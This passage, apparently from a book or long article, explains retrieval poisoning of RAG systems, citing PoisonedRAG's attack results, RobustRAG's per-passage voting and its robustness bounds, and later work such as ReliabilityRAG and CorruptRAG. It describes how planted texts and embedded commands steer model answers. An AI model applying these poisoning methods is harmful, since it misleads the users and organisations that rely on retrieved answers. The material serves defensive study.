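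Consistency is also a poor sign of accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult questions from a science benchmark. All four models got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to repeat it from run to run, with an average consistency of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. The sample is small, with 12 shared wrong answers in one comparison, and the overlap there was not statistically significant. Still, a program that treated consistency as confidence would have accepted many of these errors.

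Repeated extraction is more useful when the runs read the page in different ways. For example, a system can compare an image of the page with the parsed text, or use several rendering engines. But if a false total is printed in ordinary type, every method will reproduce it.

### Five planted texts among millions

Some systems do have several documents to compare. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, for example, looks up passages in a collection before it answers a question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone who adds a few texts to the collection can choose the answer. Meta's trained model resisted the false statements in this attack less well than it resisted commands.

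The attacker needs only a text that the search will retrieve and the model will base its answer on, not access to the model or to the other texts. Zou and colleagues planted five short texts for each of 100 questions in systems that retrieve five passages per question. The table gives the results for Google's PaLM 2 when the attacker did not know which search method the system used.

| Collection | Clean texts | Planted texts among the five retrieved, on average | False answer given |
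|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 4.8 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 5.0 | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 4.5 | 91% |

Without an attack, the same systems answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly. The attack took little effort, since each planted text needed fewer than three requests to GPT-4 on average. Texts containing a command to give the false answer succeeded less often, at 62% on Natural Questions, partly because the search retrieved fewer of them.

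The size of the collection gave almost no protection, because the search returned only five texts, nearly all of them from the attacker. A vote among those five would also have produced the false answer.

### One answer from each passage

An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a command in one passage can change how the model treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG to prevent this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, or says that it does not know, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. A program then combines the answers.

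How the program combines them depends on the task. For multiple-choice questions it counts votes, which would also suit a field with a fixed list of labels. Short answers in free text are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. For these, RobustRAG collects the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps those with a count of at least

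μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword needs a count of two, so a single planted passage can't get a new word through alone. If only five produce an answer, the threshold drops to one and every keyword survives. This may explain why some attacks still succeeded.

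A third method suits longer texts. At each step, the model calculates the probabilities of the next token separately for each passage, and the program adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

### How many planted passages a majority can withstand

Counting gives the limit for a plain vote. Let a be the number of honest passages that support the right answer, b the number that support its strongest rival, and m the number of planted passages. In the worst case, every planted passage counts as a vote for the rival.

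If the planted passages join the honest ones and displace none of them, the rival has b + m votes. The right answer wins if a > b + m, or

a − b > m

If the attacker can replace any m honest passages, the worst choice is to remove m that support the right answer. That answer then has a − m votes and the rival has b + m, so the right answer wins only if

a − b > 2m

Each replaced passage counts double, because it takes a vote from one side and gives one to the other.

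Most search systems return a list of fixed length, so a new passage also pushes an old one off the end. The attacker doesn't choose which one goes, since the lowest-ranked passages drop out first. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only the honest passages that remain after m have dropped out. If a′ and b′ are their votes, the right answer is safe when

a′ − b′ > m

Suppose ten passages give seven votes for the right answer and two for a rival, and one has no answer.

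| What the attacker can do | Planted passages the vote withstands |
|---|---|
| Add passages without displacing any | 4 |
| Add passages to a list of ten | 2 to 4, depending on which passages drop out |
| Replace any passages | 2 |

Passages without an answer add no protection. If only two of ten passages mention the invoice total and an attacker replaces one of them, the vote is tied.

### Results and costs of separate answers

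Xiang and colleagues used conditions like these to calculate the share of questions for which no single planted passage among ten could produce a wrong answer, whatever it contained. The share was 69% to 71% for multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% for short-answer questions. Unlike the results of the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, these figures do not depend on which attacks the researchers tried, but they do vary with the number of passages the attacker controls. When five of the ten were planted, the calculation could not rule out a wrong answer for any question.

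The researchers also tested actual attacks with one planted passage among ten. The table gives the share of questions that received the attacker's answer. The false statements came from PoisonedRAG.

| Model and questions | Planted text | No defence | Keywords | Next-token totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | Command | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | False statement | 80% | 15% | 11% |
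| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | Command | 85% | 11% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | False statement | 37% | 12% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | Command | 97% | 12% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | False statement | 76% | 11% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | Command | 93% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | False statement | 38% | 9% | 5% |

Unlike defences that look for commands or train models to ignore them, RobustRAG worked about equally well against commands and false statements. It can work without recognising a planted passage, as long as the other passages outvote it.

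The defence had little effect on accuracy when nobody attacked. With Llama-2-7B, for example, accuracy on multiple-choice questions went from 79% to 78%. The largest loss on question answering was seven points, for Mistral-7B with next-token totals. Putting three passages in each group removed this loss, but larger groups weaken the guarantee because one planted passage corrupts the answer from its whole group.

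RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. Running ten separate queries takes less than ten times as long because each query contains only one passage. The models are old and each question set has only 100 questions, so the accuracy figures are less useful today than the counting argument, which doesn't depend on the model.

Answering from each document separately does not work for every question. If one document gives a contractor's daily rate and another gives the number of days, neither contains the total. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into parts and voting on each part, but they tested only questions that a single passage can answer.

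### Later attacks and defences

A planted text can succeed without outnumbering the retrieved texts that give the right answer. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, one false statement among ten passages fooled an undefended Mistral-7B on 80% of the RealtimeQA questions. An ordinary system that reads several passages together does not count how many support each answer, and a single passage written to answer the exact question can outweigh several that mention the answer in passing. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which proposes CorruptRAG as a more practical attack, therefore understates attacks like PoisonedRAG when it argues that they work only if the planted texts are in the majority.

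*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) keeps RobustRAG's first step but changes how the system combines the answers. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, which means 45 comparisons for ten documents. The program looks for a large set of documents whose answers are all compatible, and uses the search ranking to choose between sets. The main model then answers the question from the full text of the chosen documents, which preserves details that a list of keywords would lose.

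ReliabilityRAG can use the search ranking to settle a close vote. If two documents give a total of €4,180 and two give €6,180, a plain vote ends in a tie, but ReliabilityRAG can prefer the pair that the search engine ranked higher. This helps if rank reflects reliability. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it, and PoisonedRAG's texts resemble the question so closely that a similarity search may well rank them first. A web search engine that also considers a site's reputation would be harder to manipulate.

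Planted documents can also agree with each other, as five copies of the same false claim would. A system that looks for consistency therefore still needs more honest documents than planted ones, or a reliable reason to prefer the honest ones.

### Documents with no second source

A vote across documents can work only if the answers are comparable. A schema makes some fields easy to compare, since a program can convert "€4,180.00" and "4180 EUR" to the same number. Descriptions of work are harder, because "making good" and "replacing" may refer to the same doors.

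The sources also have to be independent. Ten web pages that repeat one press release provide only one source's evidence, and an attacker can publish the same false claim on several sites. Xiang and colleagues assume that few of the top results are malicious because a search engine has selected them. That reason doesn't apply to a shared folder or an inbox that accepts files from anyone.

An invoice usually fails these conditions because one person wrote all of it. The association could divide it into passages and take a vote, but the joiner controls every passage. An honest invoice may state its total only once, so a vote would favour a dishonest one that repeats a false total on every page. A second copy of the invoice, or the email it came with, has the same author. Applicants likewise write their own résumés, cover letters and online profiles, and can put the same invented job in all three.

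Independent evidence has to come from someone other than the document's author. For an invoice, the association can consult the purchase order, a record of the hours worked or the tenant who let the joiner in. For a résumé, an employer can ask a former manager, a university or a licensing body. Each source covers only some fields. The purchase order can reveal a false total, but it might not show whether the work was a repair or an improvement, so the association may need a photograph or a surveyor's visit. An employer cannot easily look up most of the skills that applicants hide in white text, but an interviewer can ask about them.

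Outside records can also disagree with honest documents. Suppose the association receives 1,000 invoices. One has a false total, and 40 others differ from their purchase orders because someone approved extra work by phone. A comparison flags all 41, and a clerk has to ask whoever ordered the work about each one, because the supplier's answer would come from the same source as the invoice.

An organisation extracting access rules can compare a policy with the last approved version and see who added each sentence. Habib and colleagues recommend such controls on where a document came from and whether anyone has altered it. They also intend experts to review the pipeline's output, with each rule shown beside its source sentence. A rule extracted from a planted permission matches its source sentence, so a reviewer who checks only for a match is repeating the source check by hand. To reject the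 rule, the reviewer has to know which permissions the organisation agreed to, or ask someone who does.
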